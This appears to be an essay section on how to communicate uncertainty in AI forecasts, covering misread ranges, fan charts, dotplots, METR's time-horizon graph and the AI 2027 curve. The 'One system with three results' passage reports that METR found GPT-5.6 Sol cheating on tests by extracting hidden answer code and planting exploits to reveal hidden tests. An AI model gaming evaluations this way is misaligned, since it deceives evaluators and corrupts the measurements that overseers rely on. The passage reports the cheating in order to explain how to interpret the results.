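Two end points don't show where the probability lies between them, so readers have to guess. Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015), in *At Home on the Range*, ran three studies and found that these guesses vary a great deal. Some people picture a flat distribution, with every value in the range equally likely, and others picture a peak in the middle. People who were better with numbers were more likely to picture something like a bell curve. *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* reports almost the reverse, with highly numerate participants more prone to infer a roughly flat distribution, though their estimates were more accurate overall. Forecasters therefore can't count on even an educated audience to infer the right distribution.

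In the example above, each expert gives a 50% chance of arrival by 2036. A reader who sees only "80% chance between 2028 and 2060" and assumes each year in that range is equally likely will put the chance of arrival by 2036 at 30%, which is the 10% before 2028 plus a quarter of the 80%. A reader who pictures a bell curve will put the median at 2044, the middle of the range, which is eight years later than the experts' median.

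Dieckmann and colleagues found that adding a best estimate to a range made people more likely to picture a bell curve, and that simple graphics led people to interpret the range more similarly. When a forecast is skewed, the best estimate also shows readers that the middle of the forecast isn't the middle of the range.

Readers' wishes also affect how they interpret a range. *Seeing what you want to see* (Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues, 2017) reports two later studies in which people's motives and worldviews influenced how they pictured the distribution behind an ambiguous range. The effect remained after the researchers controlled for numeracy and fluid intelligence, but it was weaker when they made the correct interpretation clear. Nobody has repeated this with AI forecasts, but a start-up founder might read "2028 to 2060" as "possibly 2028", while a minister with other priorities might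 read it as "possibly 2060".

People also treat the ends of a range as hard limits. In experiments that Teigen reviews, participants judged nearly any outcome inside a range to have been correctly predicted, even one exactly at the edge, but were much less likely to say so of an outcome just beyond it. The probability attached to the range made no difference. But the outcome should fall outside an 80% range one time in five. If the milestone arrived in 2061, many people would call the forecast wrong, though the forecaster had given a 10% chance to dates after 2060.

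### How people misread confidence intervals

Even researchers who use confidence intervals often misunderstand them. In *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals* (2014), Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues gave a questionnaire to 442 first-year psychology students, 34 master's students and 120 researchers at Dutch universities. It described a professor who reports a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 0.4 for a mean. Participants then marked six statements about this result, all of which were false, as true or false.

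| Statement | First-year students who agreed | Researchers who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| The true mean has a 95% chance of being somewhere from 0.1 to 0.4 | 58% | 59% |
| The result justifies 95% confidence that the true mean is in the range from 0.1 to 0.4 | 49% | 55% |
| If we repeated the experiment over and over, the true mean would fall between 0.1 and 0.4 in 95% of cases | 66% | 58% |

The researchers agreed with an average of 3.45 of the six statements, and the first-year students, who had never studied statistical inference, agreed with 3.51. Only 3% of the researchers rejected all six. A correct statement would have been that if the professor repeated the experiment over and over, 95% of the intervals would contain the true mean.

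The study probably exaggerates how firmly people hold these mistaken beliefs. Participants had to answer every question and couldn't say "don't know", so someone who guessed at random would have agreed with three statements on average. Hoekstra, Morey and Wagenmakers (2018) also mention a critique by Miller and Ulrich, who argued that some of the statements could be correct. Even so, the researchers did no better than beginners, so very few people will understand the technical meaning of a bare "95% CI" in a forecast.

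A forecaster's range for an arrival date is a credible interval, so the reading that Hoekstra and colleagues marked as wrong is correct here. She can avoid the confusion by leaving out the word "interval" and writing "I give an 80% chance that it arrives between 2028 and 2060".

For a measured quantity such as a time horizon, forgetting what a confidence interval omits is a bigger error than reading the interval as a statement of probability. METR's 95% confidence interval excludes uncertainty about how METR scored the tasks, its timing conventions and its choice of curve.

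### Why narrow ranges sound more certain

Widening a range can only raise the chance that it contains the outcome, but many people take a wide range as a sign of uncertainty. *Climate scientists' wide prediction intervals are more likely* (Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues, 2019) found this in five experiments with 923 people, mostly students and paid online participants. The experiments described two teams of climate scientists. One team might predict warming of 1.1 to 6.4°C and the other 2.2 to 5.4°C. The second range lies entirely inside the first, so the first team must be right whenever the second one is.

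Some participants judged which forecast "conveys more certainty" or more uncertainty. Most associated the narrow range with certainty and the wide one with uncertainty, which is reasonable, because a narrow range gives more information about what will happen. Others judged which forecast was more likely, or more certain, to be correct. The answer must be the wide range, but only about 40% chose it, and 25% chose the narrow one. Across both kinds of question, 45% of participants treated the narrow range as more certain and 26% the wide one.

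In a sixth experiment, 105 Oslo students read explanations of two ideas, that a wide range means uncertainty and that a wide range is more likely to be right, and rated how natural and logical each seemed. They rated the uncertainty idea only 0.42 points higher on a seven-point scale. So people can understand that a wide range is more likely to be right when someone explains it.

A range needs to be wide enough to contain the answer but narrow enough to use. The psychologists Yaniv and Foster described this in 1995 as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. Løhre and colleagues give the example of a forecast that tomorrow's temperature in Oslo will be between −35 and +35°C, which is almost certainly right but doesn't help a visitor decide what to pack. Yaniv and Foster found that people sometimes prefer a narrow range that misses the true answer to a wide one that contains it.

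This preference can be sensible if the narrow range misses by only a little. One common scoring rule for 80% ranges adds the range's width to ten times the distance by which it missed, and lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster says 2034 to 2036 and another says 2028 to 2060.

| Arrival | Score for 2034–2036 | Score for 2028–2060 |
|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 2 | 32 |
| 2037 | 2 + 10 × 1 = 12 | 32 |
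| 2045 | 2 + 10 × 9 = 92 | 32 |

If the milestone arrives in 2037, the narrow range still gets the better score because it missed by only a year. It scores better for any arrival between 2031 and 2039 and much worse outside those years. Under this rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating her true 10% and 90% quantiles, so she gains nothing by narrowing her range to sound expert or widening it to be safe.

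Readers can't apply the rule, because they have to judge the forecast before anyone knows the outcome. They can judge it mostly by the width of its range, and research that Løhre and colleagues cite found that people expect experts to give narrower ranges than novices. A forecaster who honestly says "2028 to 2060" may therefore seem less knowledgeable than one who says "2034 to 2036" with no better evidence.

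Stating a range's probability seems to help readers understand it. In a study by Teigen and colleagues, most participants said that a wide range with a 90% probability was more certain than a narrow one with 50%. Løhre and colleagues also suggest giving a narrow and a wide range together, though they warn that this complicates the message.

A reader who sees only one range may not notice whether it is wide. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) told some participants that the UK had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed, with a minimum of 1,413,000 and a maximum of 1,555,000. Others saw a range half as wide or twice as wide. The width had no statistically significant effect on how uncertain people thought the number was, though the result was close to the threshold (p = 0.055). Unlike Løhre's participants,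 who could compare two ranges, these people had no comparison to help them judge whether 142,000 was a wide range for unemployment.

Few readers of AI forecasts know whether "5 to 40 hours" is a wide range for a time horizon. A forecaster can add, for example, that the top of the range is eight times the bottom, and that a horizon doubling every three months would take nine months to grow that much.

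### One system with three results

In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's new flagship model, and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software (METR, 2026). Cheating means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

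METR calculated Sol's 50% time horizon under three ways of treating those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Two of the three estimates, and much of the interval around the other, are above 16 hours, where METR considers its tasks unreliable. Discarding the attempts also removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours, or nearly six years of full-time work.

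A single range covering all the 95% intervals would run from 5 hours to at least 11,400. It would be nearly useless, and no one could assign it a probability, because each interval assumes one treatment of cheating. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports an estimate that "swings between 11.3 and over 270 hours" depending on the treatment. Without that condition, the phrase looks like an ordinary margin of error, and a reader might take the midpoint of about 140 hours, which METR didn't obtain under any treatment.

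The shorter range does make sense as an estimate of how Sol would have done if it had never cheated. Counting every attempt in which it cheated as a failure gives roughly the lowest possible result, and counting them all as successes gives roughly the highest. This is close to what Manski asks for, a range that follows from stated assumptions. It still leaves out sampling error, and including that lowers the bottom of the range to 5 hours.

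The relevant estimate depends on what the reader wants to know. A company that wants work done as instructed should count cheating as failure, so it should use the 11.3-hour estimate. A weighted average of the three results would hide this dependence, because the three ways of treating cheating aren't competing estimates of the same quantity. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* keeps the results separate and explains that the lowest would put Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. eWeek's headline, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), states that the score depends on how cheating is counted.

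A list of cases also shows which uncertainty matters most. Changing how cheating is scored multiplies the estimate by at least 24, while the top of the interval in the standard case is eight times the bottom. At METR's fastest trend, a doubling every 89 days, a 24-fold increase would take more than a year. Adding tasks would narrow the interval but wouldn't settle how to score cheating. Testing Sol again with different instructions might be more useful, since METR believes prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

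People can choose the case they like from a list, much as Dieckmann's participants read ranges to suit themselves. A safety campaigner could quote 270 hours and an AI sceptic 11 hours. METR reduced this risk by adding its own judgment that Sol's abilities on software and research tasks were not significantly beyond the state of the art. It based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. Anyone who lists cases should add a similar judgment, because most readers have no way to choose between the cases.

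### Wording the range

The wordings below present the same forecast in several formats. It comes from the expert at the start of this section, whose 25% quantile is 2031, median is 2036 and 75% quantile is 2045.

| Format | Wording |
|---|---|
| Central figure with range | "My median is 2036, and I give an 80% chance that it arrives between 2028 and 2060." |
| Range alone | "I give an 80% chance that it arrives between 2028 and 2060." |
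| One-sided bound | "I give a 90% chance that it won't arrive before 2028. It could come decades later." |
| Several quantiles | "I give a 10% chance that it arrives by 2028, 25% by 2031, 50% by 2036, 75% by 2045 and 90% by 2060." |

Each wording needs another sentence about what the numbers leave out, such as "This assumes that governments don't ban the technology, and it doesn't account for errors in my model."

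A central figure with a range is the best choice for most purposes, because the central figure corrects the impression that every value in the range is equally likely. However, people may repeat the central figure and drop the range. METR put the range first in its summary of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, giving a horizon "between 75m and 350m (point estimate 2h42m)". This order makes the range harder to skip, but the sentence doesn't give the range's probability. The range also looks lopsided, because the uncertainty in a time horizon is multiplicative. For technical readers, "about 2.7 hours, give or take a factor of 2.2" would be a good description.

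A range with no central estimate prevents people from quoting a central figure, but readers then have to guess which values in the range are more likely. It suits a forecaster who can defend both ends of the range but has no good argument for any value between them, as with the bounds on how Sol would have done without cheating.

One-sided bounds are easy to misread. Teigen explains that when someone predicts warming of "at least 1.5 degrees", listeners expect a figure only slightly higher, perhaps 1.7, because a speaker who expected much more would have named a higher bound. This may be why headlines turned Hubinger's "more than 10%" chance of extinction into 10%. "At least" and "more than" also make a quantity sound large, while "at most" and "less than" make it sound small. The same forecast can sound like a reason to wait when stated as "probably not before 2028" and a reason to hurry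 when stated as "probably by 2060".

The 50% horizon of Anthropic's Mythos Preview became known as "at least 16 hours", a bound set by the limits of the test. METR added a warning about those limits to its chart in May 2026, the same day it added Mythos Preview, but many people probably took the figure to mean 16 or 17 hours. A better wording would be "above 16 hours, the most that METR's tasks can measure reliably, and nobody knows how far above".

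Giving several quantiles takes more space but leaves readers less to guess. The wording in the table includes the pair of ranges that Løhre and colleagues suggest, a 50% range from 2031 to 2045 inside an 80% range from 2028 to 2060. Quantiles work especially well for quantities such as time horizons or revenue. For a milestone that might never arrive, it is safer to state the chances that it will arrive by specific years.

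Giving a 50% range alongside the 90% range may also improve the forecast. People asked for 90% ranges typically make them too narrow, but a study that Teigen cites didn't find this problem when people gave 60% or 30% ranges. In another study, software developers estimating how long tasks would take gave equally wide ranges whether the researchers asked for 90%, 75% or 50% confidence. A forecaster who writes down both a 50% and a 90% range will at least notice if they are the same.

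The sentence about omissions should include the largest one and the direction in which it probably shifts the result. METR's published horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours in March 2026, and METR then recalculated it under other reasonable assumptions.

| Change to the analysis | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Treat every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
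| Adjust for errors in the human completion times | 7.6 hours |
| Use only tasks that METR hasn't made public | 7.2 hours |
| Use only private tasks and adjust for timing errors | 5.3 hours |

The first change gives Opus 4.6 credit for tasks it had failed, yet it lowers the model's horizon. Without those failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length. The adjustment for timing errors is very uncertain, and METR warns against relying on the exact figures. Most of the alternatives METR tried gave estimates inside the wide confidence interval, and it still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty.

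Most of the alternative analyses give a shorter horizon than METR's 12 hours, but the interval can't show that. A reader who sees 12 hours with a range on both sides will assume that the true figure is as likely to be higher as lower. METR could add a sentence after the interval: "Other reasonable analyses mostly give a shorter horizon, and some give less than half."

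## Drawing the uncertainty in a chart

Many readers of a forecast chart look only at the line in the middle, and some don't realize that the shading around it has to do with uncertainty. This weakens the chart's advantage over a sentence with a single date, which is that it can show the whole distribution.

### Error bars

An error bar is a thin line through an estimate that runs from the bottom of a range to the top. The same mark can stand for different ranges. If a researcher takes 100 measurements with a standard deviation of 10, a bar for the standard deviation extends 10 units each way, a bar for the standard error of the mean extends 1 unit, and a bar for the 95% confidence interval extends about 2. Readers need a caption to know which range the bar shows.

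Readers can misjudge error bars even with a good caption. Kay, Kola and colleagues, in *When (ish) is My Bus?* (2016), point out that people assume two estimates don't really differ if their bars overlap. If two independent estimates each have a standard error of 1, their 95% bars overlap unless the estimates are at least 3.9 units apart, but a gap of 2.8 is already statistically significant. Kay and colleagues also think readers tend to discount error bars because the bars look like an addition to the estimate rather than part of it.

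Some readers don't realize that a chart shows a range of possible outcomes. The psychologists Susan Joslyn and Sonia Savelli showed people weather forecasts in which a bracket marked the 80% range for the next day's high temperature. More than a third took the ends of the bracket for the daytime high and the night-time low, even though a key explained the bracket. People who read the same range in words rarely made this mistake. Joslyn and Savelli call it the "deterministic construal error". They warn that most studies of charts can't detect it, because the researchers tell participants beforehand that the chart shows uncertainty.

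METR's error bar for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and someone new to the subject could easily mistake it for the range of task lengths the model can handle. Error bars work best for comparing several measured values, with a sentence next to the chart explaining what the bars cover.

### Fan charts and the hurricane cone

A fan chart plots a central forecast for a quantity such as inflation and shades the likely range around it. The shading is darkest where outcomes are most likely, and the fan widens with time because the distant future is harder to forecast.

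The Bank of England made the format famous when it published a fan chart for inflation in February 1996. Its forecasters chose the most likely inflation rate for each quarter, set the width of the fan mainly from their past errors, and judged whether inflation was more likely to land above or below the chosen rate. To make the fan wider on one side, they joined halves of two bell curves with different widths. Suppose the most likely rate is 2%, with a spread of 1 point below it and 1.5 points above it. The chance that inflation ends up above 2% is then 1.5/(1 + 1.5), or 60%, and the mean is 2.4%. A reader who assumes that inflation is equally likely to fall on either side of the darkest part of the fan, around 2%, will underestimate the chance of higher inflation.

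In later versions, the darkest band covered 30% of the probability and the whole fan covered 90%. The remaining 10% was the chance that inflation would land in the blank part of the chart, as it did after the pandemic. In August 2021, the Bank expected inflation to peak at about 4%, but it reached 11.1% in October 2022. A fan based on past errors makes little allowance for new kinds of shocks.

The Bank then asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. His report of April 2024 advised it to drop the fan charts. He thought they had weak conceptual foundations, conveyed little that the Bank couldn't say more directly, and got little attention from the public. He wanted it to publish alternative scenarios next to its central forecast instead. The Bank has since moved in that direction. In late 2024 it described three cases for how persistent inflation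 might be, and in May 2025 it published two scenarios alongside its central projection, one with weaker demand and one with more persistent inflation.

The advice to replace fan charts with scenarios suits a central bank, which can explain how it would respond to each scenario. An AI forecaster usually has no response to explain, and if she makes the same change she may stop reporting probabilities. For a quantity that changes over time, such as a time horizon or a company's revenue, she could publish a fan chart and describe in words one or two futures that would fall outside it.

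The hurricane cone is roughly a fan chart on a map, and many people misread its edge as the limit of the danger. The US National Hurricane Center has traditionally drawn a circle around the storm's expected position at each future time, large enough to contain two-thirds of its forecast errors from the previous five years. The outline of these circles forms the cone. It shows only where the centre of the storm may go, so people well outside it can still suffer wind and flooding, and the centre will fall outside any given circle about a third of the time.

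People also mistake the widening cone in a hurricane forecast for a growing storm. In experiments by Ian Ruginski, Lace Padilla and colleagues, participants who saw a cone were more likely to think the hurricane would get bigger than those who saw a set of possible tracks. Readers could make a similar mistake with a fan chart of AI progress, because its upper edge curves away from the central path and may look like a forecast that progress will speed up.

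### Cumulative curves

A cumulative curve is the most natural way to display an arrival date. The horizontal axis shows dates, and the curve's height at each date shows the chance that the milestone has arrived by then. For the earlier lognormal forecast with a 20% chance of "never", the curve passes through 35% at the end of 2030 and flattens out below 80%. The median is the date where the curve crosses 50%, and the gap between the flat part of the curve and 100% is the chance that the milestone never arrives.

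The more familiar alternative is a density curve, which is highest where the probability is most concentrated. It draws attention to this peak, the mode, but the peak's position depends on the axis. Assuming the milestone arrives, the density for this forecast peaks in late 2028 on an ordinary time axis, but at the start of 2032 if the same forecast is plotted with the wait on a logarithmic axis. A cumulative curve gives the same chance for the same date on either axis.

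Cumulative curves long had a poor reputation. Kay and colleagues cite an early comparison by Ibrekk and Morgan, which found that participants were unfamiliar with the curves and needed training to use them. People had particular trouble estimating the mean because the curve doesn't mark it. That matters less for an arrival date, where the mean is rarely useful.

### A 20-dot plot, step by step

A quantile dotplot replaces the smooth curve with a small number of dots, each standing for an equal share of the probability. A forecaster could make one for the same forecast like this:

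1. Choose the number of dots. With 20 dots, each stands for a 5% chance.
2. Set aside dots for "never". A 20% chance takes four dots, which leaves 16 for dates.
3. Find the middle of each dot's share of the probability. The first dot covers the earliest 5%, so it goes at the 2.5% quantile. The next go at 7.5%, 12.5% and so on, up to 77.5%.
4. Convert these quantiles to dates. The forecast reaches 2.5% in 2027, 7.5% and 12.5% in 2028, and 77.5% in 2059. The full list is 2027, 2028, 2028, 2029, 2029, 2030, 2030, 2031, 2032, 2033, 2034, 2035, 2037, 2040, 2045 and 2059.
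5. Divide the axis into equal periods and stack the dots in each.

With periods of four years, turned on its side, the result looks like this:

| Arrival | Dots |
|---|---|
| 2027–2030 | ●●●●●●● |
| 2031–2034 | ●●●● |
| 2035–2038 | ●● |
| 2039–2042 | ● |
| 2043–2046 | ● |
| 2047–2050 | |
| 2051–2054 | |
| 2055–2058 | |
| 2059–2062 | ● |
| Never | ●●●● |

A reader can find the chance of arrival by the end of 2034 by counting 11 dots and multiplying by 5%, which gives 55%. She can also start from the risk she is willing to take. Vega's *Quantile Dot Plot Example* uses bus arrivals, where someone willing to miss the bus 2 times out of 20 counts two dots from the left and gets to the stop by the time the second dot marks. A school system that accepts a 10% chance of being unprepared for the AI milestone would also count two dots and find that it has to be ready in 2028.

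*Subtleties of discretized density plots* explains that the forecaster can choose both the number of dots and the width of the periods. Wide periods hide detail. For example, the table above doesn't show whether the seven earliest dots are in 2027 or 2030. Twenty dots can't show a 1% risk, so a forecaster who cares about one should use 100 dots or state the risk separately.

### What the bus experiments found

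Kay and colleagues invented quantile dotplots for people who use their phones to check when a bus will come. In an experiment, users of a bus arrival app estimated probabilities from several kinds of chart. Their estimates varied about 1.15 times less with a dotplot containing few dots than with a density plot, a small improvement in precision of 1 to 3 percentage points. Users were also more confident in their estimates with the dotplots but found the density plots more attractive, and Kay and colleagues recommend either.

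People can read a probability correctly and still decide badly, so Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) tested decisions in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*. Participants used a simulated bus app to decide repeatedly when to go to the stop. A computer then picked the bus's arrival time at random from the forecast, and participants could earn more by waiting less. The app showed either a single predicted time or one of several displays of uncertainty, including text, intervals, density plots, cumulative curves and dotplots.

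People who saw 50-dot plots made choices worth 97% of the best possible expected payoff (95% confidence interval 95% to 98%). That was 5 percentage points more than people who saw only a predicted time. Their choices were also more consistent. Cumulative curves did nearly as well, and better than the density plots and intervals that designers often consider easier to understand. Text did worse than both dot plots and cumulative curves, and how well it worked depended on which probability it gave.

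These results are good evidence for dotplots and cumulative curves, but after each decision participants saw when the bus had come, and with the best displays their payoffs improved by about 5 percentage points during the experiment. People reading a forecast of when an automated coder will arrive don't get this repeated feedback. Some of the same researchers later found that the display with the most accurate estimates doesn't always lead to the best decisions, which is another reason not to assume that the bus results apply to AI forecasts.

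The dots may be more useful than the experiments can show. A chart with four dots labelled "never" is hard to mistake for a forecast of a single year, and journalists can describe it in one sentence: "In 7 of 20 equally likely futures, the milestone arrives by the end of 2030."

### Animated outcomes and sample paths

An animation can also replace an abstract range. In a hypothetical outcome plot, each frame shows one random draw from the forecast. In 2015, Jessica Hullman, Paul Resnick and Eytan Adar compared these animations with error bars and violin plots (a kind of density plot). People were about equally accurate with all three for most questions about a single quantity, but they were much more accurate with the animation when judging how reliably one quantity exceeded another.

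An animated chart could help with AI milestones that depend on each other. Suppose a forecaster's median is 2030 for an automated coder and 2032 for a superhuman AI researcher. Error bars for the two dates would overlap by years and might suggest that the order could easily reverse. If each frame shows both dates from the same simulated future, readers will see that the researcher nearly always comes later.

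*Hypothetical Outcome Plots Help Untrained Observers Judge Trends in Ambiguous Data* (Kale, Nguyen and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments on a task like judging whether a jobs report shows growth. Participants saw a sample of data and decided which of two trends had produced it. They could decide correctly from weaker evidence with animations as a guide than with static displays such as error bars.

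Animations take time to watch, and a reader who looks away early sees only a small sample of the possible outcomes. If the true chance of arrival by 2030 is 30%, the share of frames showing arrival by then has a standard error of 10 percentage points after 20 frames. After 100 frames, the standard error is just under 5 points. A dotplot doesn't have this problem, because the forecaster places the dots at fixed quantiles instead of drawing them at random. Dotplots also work in printed newspapers and reports, which can't use animations.

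Forecasters can draw many sample paths on one chart, each showing a simulated future from start to finish. Unlike a fan chart, the paths show whether a typical future is smooth or full of jumps and pauses. In hurricane forecasts, they also avoid the impression that the storm is growing. But Padilla and colleagues found that people thought an oil rig was in more danger when one of the hurricane tracks happened to run through it, even though the forecaster could have drawn a different sample. Forecasters should therefore show enough paths that no single one stands out, and shouldn't pick one out in a bright colour without explaining why.

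### Sets of scenarios

A scenario chart has a few lines, each showing what would happen under stated assumptions. This format suits outcomes that depend on a decision or an identifiable event. But scenarios usually come without probabilities, so readers have to guess how likely each one is, and they often assume the middle one is the forecast.

The International Energy Agency's April 2025 report *Energy and AI* sets out four cases for the electricity use of the world's data centres, which used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024.

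| Case | Assumption | Use in 2035 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | Faster AI adoption and fewer bottlenecks | Over 1,700 |
| Base | Current trends and policies | About 1,200 |
| High Efficiency | Faster gains in hardware and software efficiency | About 970 |
| Headwinds | Slower adoption and local bottlenecks | About 700 |

The highest case is about two and a half times the lowest. But the best-known figure, 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, comes from the Base Case alone. The agency's announcement led with it and compared it with Japan's entire electricity consumption. In the High Efficiency Case, demand doesn't reach that level until about 2035, and in the Headwinds Case, demand is still well below it then.

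The agency made this outcome likely by calling one case "Base", which makes it sound like the forecast and the other three like variations on it. A journalist with room for one number will choose that one, and without probabilities she has no easy way to describe the others. The agency could have led with "between 700 and 1,700 terawatt-hours by 2035, up from 415 today", and explained that the result depends mostly on how fast AI spreads and how efficient it becomes. It could also have named each case after its assumptions, such as "current trends", so that anyone quoting the number would also show that it depends on those trends continuing.

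### METR's graph

METR's time-horizon graph is probably the most widely shared chart in AI. Each dot shows an AI system's release date on the horizontal axis and its 50% time horizon on the vertical axis. METR usually makes the vertical axis logarithmic, so every doubling takes up the same space, whether from one minute to two or from eight hours to 16. A horizon that doubles at a steady rate then forms a straight line. On an ordinary axis, the same dots stay near the bottom for years and then rise steeply.

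The logarithmic axis also makes error bars look shorter. On a chart that runs from 2 seconds to 20 hours 25 minutes, the bar for Claude Opus 4.5 takes up about a quarter of the height, compared with about nine-tenths on a linear axis. The logarithmic version is fairer, because the uncertainty is multiplicative, but a casual reader may not notice that the value at the top of the bar is 11 times the value at the bottom.

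METR's choice of what to plot matters more than its choice of scale. Across all of METR's tasks, OpenAI's o3 scored about 66%, GPT-5 about 70% and Opus 4.5 about 75%. Converted to time horizons, the same results give Opus 4.5 a horizon roughly twice as long as GPT-5's and three times as long as o3's. A sceptic could plot the raw scores and say that seven months of heavy investment had added only nine percentage points. Both charts would be accurate, but a score can't go above 100%, so it will always seem to level off as systems approach the limit of the test.

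The conversion also makes the dots sensitive to a few results. *How to game the METR plot* notes that only 14 tasks were in the range of lengths that then separated the leading systems, so one or two extra successes could move a dot a long way. METR has since added more long tasks, but still has few at the top of the range.

People often misread the graph as a forecast of something it doesn't measure. According to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), optimists use it to claim that AGI is close, worriers use it as evidence of a coming apocalypse, and chief executives have changed strategy because AI might replace whole departments. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* says readers turned the original paper into a prediction of AGI within five years. The paper's forecast was that AI could automate many month-long software tasks by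 then, if its results generalized to real software work. Thompson (2026), in *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood*, thinks this happens because a measurement loses precision as it becomes a popular meme.

METR bears some of the blame. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praise the technical paper for its careful warnings but complain that METR's blog and tweets left them out. They also consider the vertical axis arbitrary. They think one reasonable set of word-counting and question-answering tasks could give GPT-4 a horizon of 30 seconds, and another could give it a horizon of 20 minutes. METR now agrees in its FAQ that horizons for different kinds of work probably vary by several orders of magnitude. It says it has found similar exponential trends in other fields, at different levels.

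The most serious objection is that METR's tasks are too tidy, and that harder, more realistic ones would show a flatter trend. METR scored its longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the AI has to compete with others or whether one mistake can ruin everything. The average score was 3.2 out of 16 and no task scored above 8, while METR thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin notes that no model in the original paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. He thinks METR should have made that its main result.

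METR answers that AI systems do worse on messier tasks but have improved on them at a similar rate. If so, the line for messy tasks is lower but about as steep. The answer is convincing for the tasks METR tested, but even the messier half of those tasks is much cleaner than most jobs, so it doesn't establish how fast AI is improving at work like writing a research paper. METR also reports that AI systems perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic tests score it.

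Witkin has another reason to expect a flatter line. METR's own engineers solved problems from METR's code 5 to 18 times faster than its paid participants did. If people who knew the material would also have been several times faster on the long tasks, but not on the very short ones, horizons have grown less than the graph shows. METR (2026) replies that its tasks vary in length by a factor of about 10,000, so errors of this kind wouldn't change the doubling time much.

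If METR's times for the longest tasks are five times too high and its times for shorter tasks are right, a rough calculation supports METR on the long-run trend but not on the recent one. GPT-2 had a horizon of about two seconds in early 2019, GPT-4 about five minutes in early 2023, and Opus 4.5 nearly five hours in late 2025.

| Period | Doubling time as measured | If Opus 4.5's horizon is five times too high |
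|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to Opus 4.5 | 6.2 months | 7.5 months |
| GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 | 5.5 months | 9.1 months |

The long-run figure changes by about a fifth, but the recent one changes by two-thirds, which turns an apparent acceleration into a slowdown. An error that large is probably unrealistic. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of individual human attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that capping all tasks at eight hours would lower recent horizons by only 10–15%. But this analysis measures how much people's times vary, so it can't detect a bias that all the participants share, such as not knowing the code.

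The shaded band around METR's trend line doesn't cover this problem because, as Witkin points out, it treats the human times as fixed. It also can't show doubt about the shape of the line. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* finds that four shapes fit the existing data equally well but give different forecasts. If the trend stays straight on the logarithmic axis, a horizon of 125 years arrives between June 2031 and October 2033, with 95% probability. If it bends upwards, the range is July 2028 to March 2032. METR has shown that an exponential trend fits its early data much better than a hyperbola or a straight line on an ordinary axis, but that doesn't rule out a gentler bend. Anyone who extends the graph into the future should draw at least two lines, each with its own band.

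### The AI 2027 curve

AI 2027 came with a forecast for a "superhuman coder", an AI that does an AI researcher's coding work 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. Its chart on Twitter extended METR's graph with a curve that rose steeply from the data points to reach that level in March 2027. In June 2025, a critic who writes as titotal went through the code behind the forecast and complained that the model hadn't produced the curve.

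Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo agreed that the graph was "not closely representative" of a typical run of the model in which superhuman coders arrive in March 2027. They apologized, promised to do better in future, and gave titotal $500 for finding this and other mistakes. Despite the criticisms, they stood by their main conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility.

The accurate curve would also have looked strange. In one version of the model, to which the forecasters gave roughly 40% of the weight, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take only 4.5/0.1, or 45 months, so the curve becomes vertical in less than four years. When titotal put 2030 into the formula, the result was a negative number of hours with an imaginary part. titotal acknowledges that the formula can still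 be useful before the curve becomes vertical, and the model switches to a different method once the horizon is long enough. But the assumed 10% greatly affects the result, and the original model treated it as exact.

When a Reddit user changed the model's initial horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035. Much of the forecast came from the assumed shape of the curve, even though the chart makes METR's measurements look like the evidence for it.

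The wider dispute was about presentation. AI 2027 had an impressive website, research appendices and simulation charts, and nearly a million people visited the site within weeks. In titotal's view, this presentation made a questionable model look like rigorous science. Lifland and Kokotajlo defended publishing the imperfect model because they considered it the "least bad" one available, and because publishing it let people see where their estimates came from and gave critics like titotal something to work on. In a later comment that Kokotajlo hadn't endorsed, Lifland added that the website called the scenario a best guess, and that a chart at the top of the forecast showed three distributions, one with a median of 2032.

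One reader objected that if a curve is very sensitive to its inputs and the forecasters choose those inputs by intuition, they might as well draw it by hand. Lifland thought the label "for illustrative purposes only" would be too strong for the model's graphs, because he believed the model deserved real weight, but he agreed that the graph he had apologized for needed a clearer label. He was also reluctant to add a prominent warning that the forecast relied on intuitive inputs, because he feared that readers outside his community would then dismiss it entirely. He admitted that this might be motivated reasoning.

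His fear is understandable, but the openness he describes mostly helped people who could read the code. Nearly everyone else relied on the chart. A forecaster can include the warning in the chart without seeming to apologize by drawing measurements as solid dots, model output as a solid line, and anything she sketched by hand as a dashed line, and by labeling each on the chart itself. People usually share the image without the page around it, so most of them wouldn't have seen a label in the text below.

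## Saying how firm a probability is

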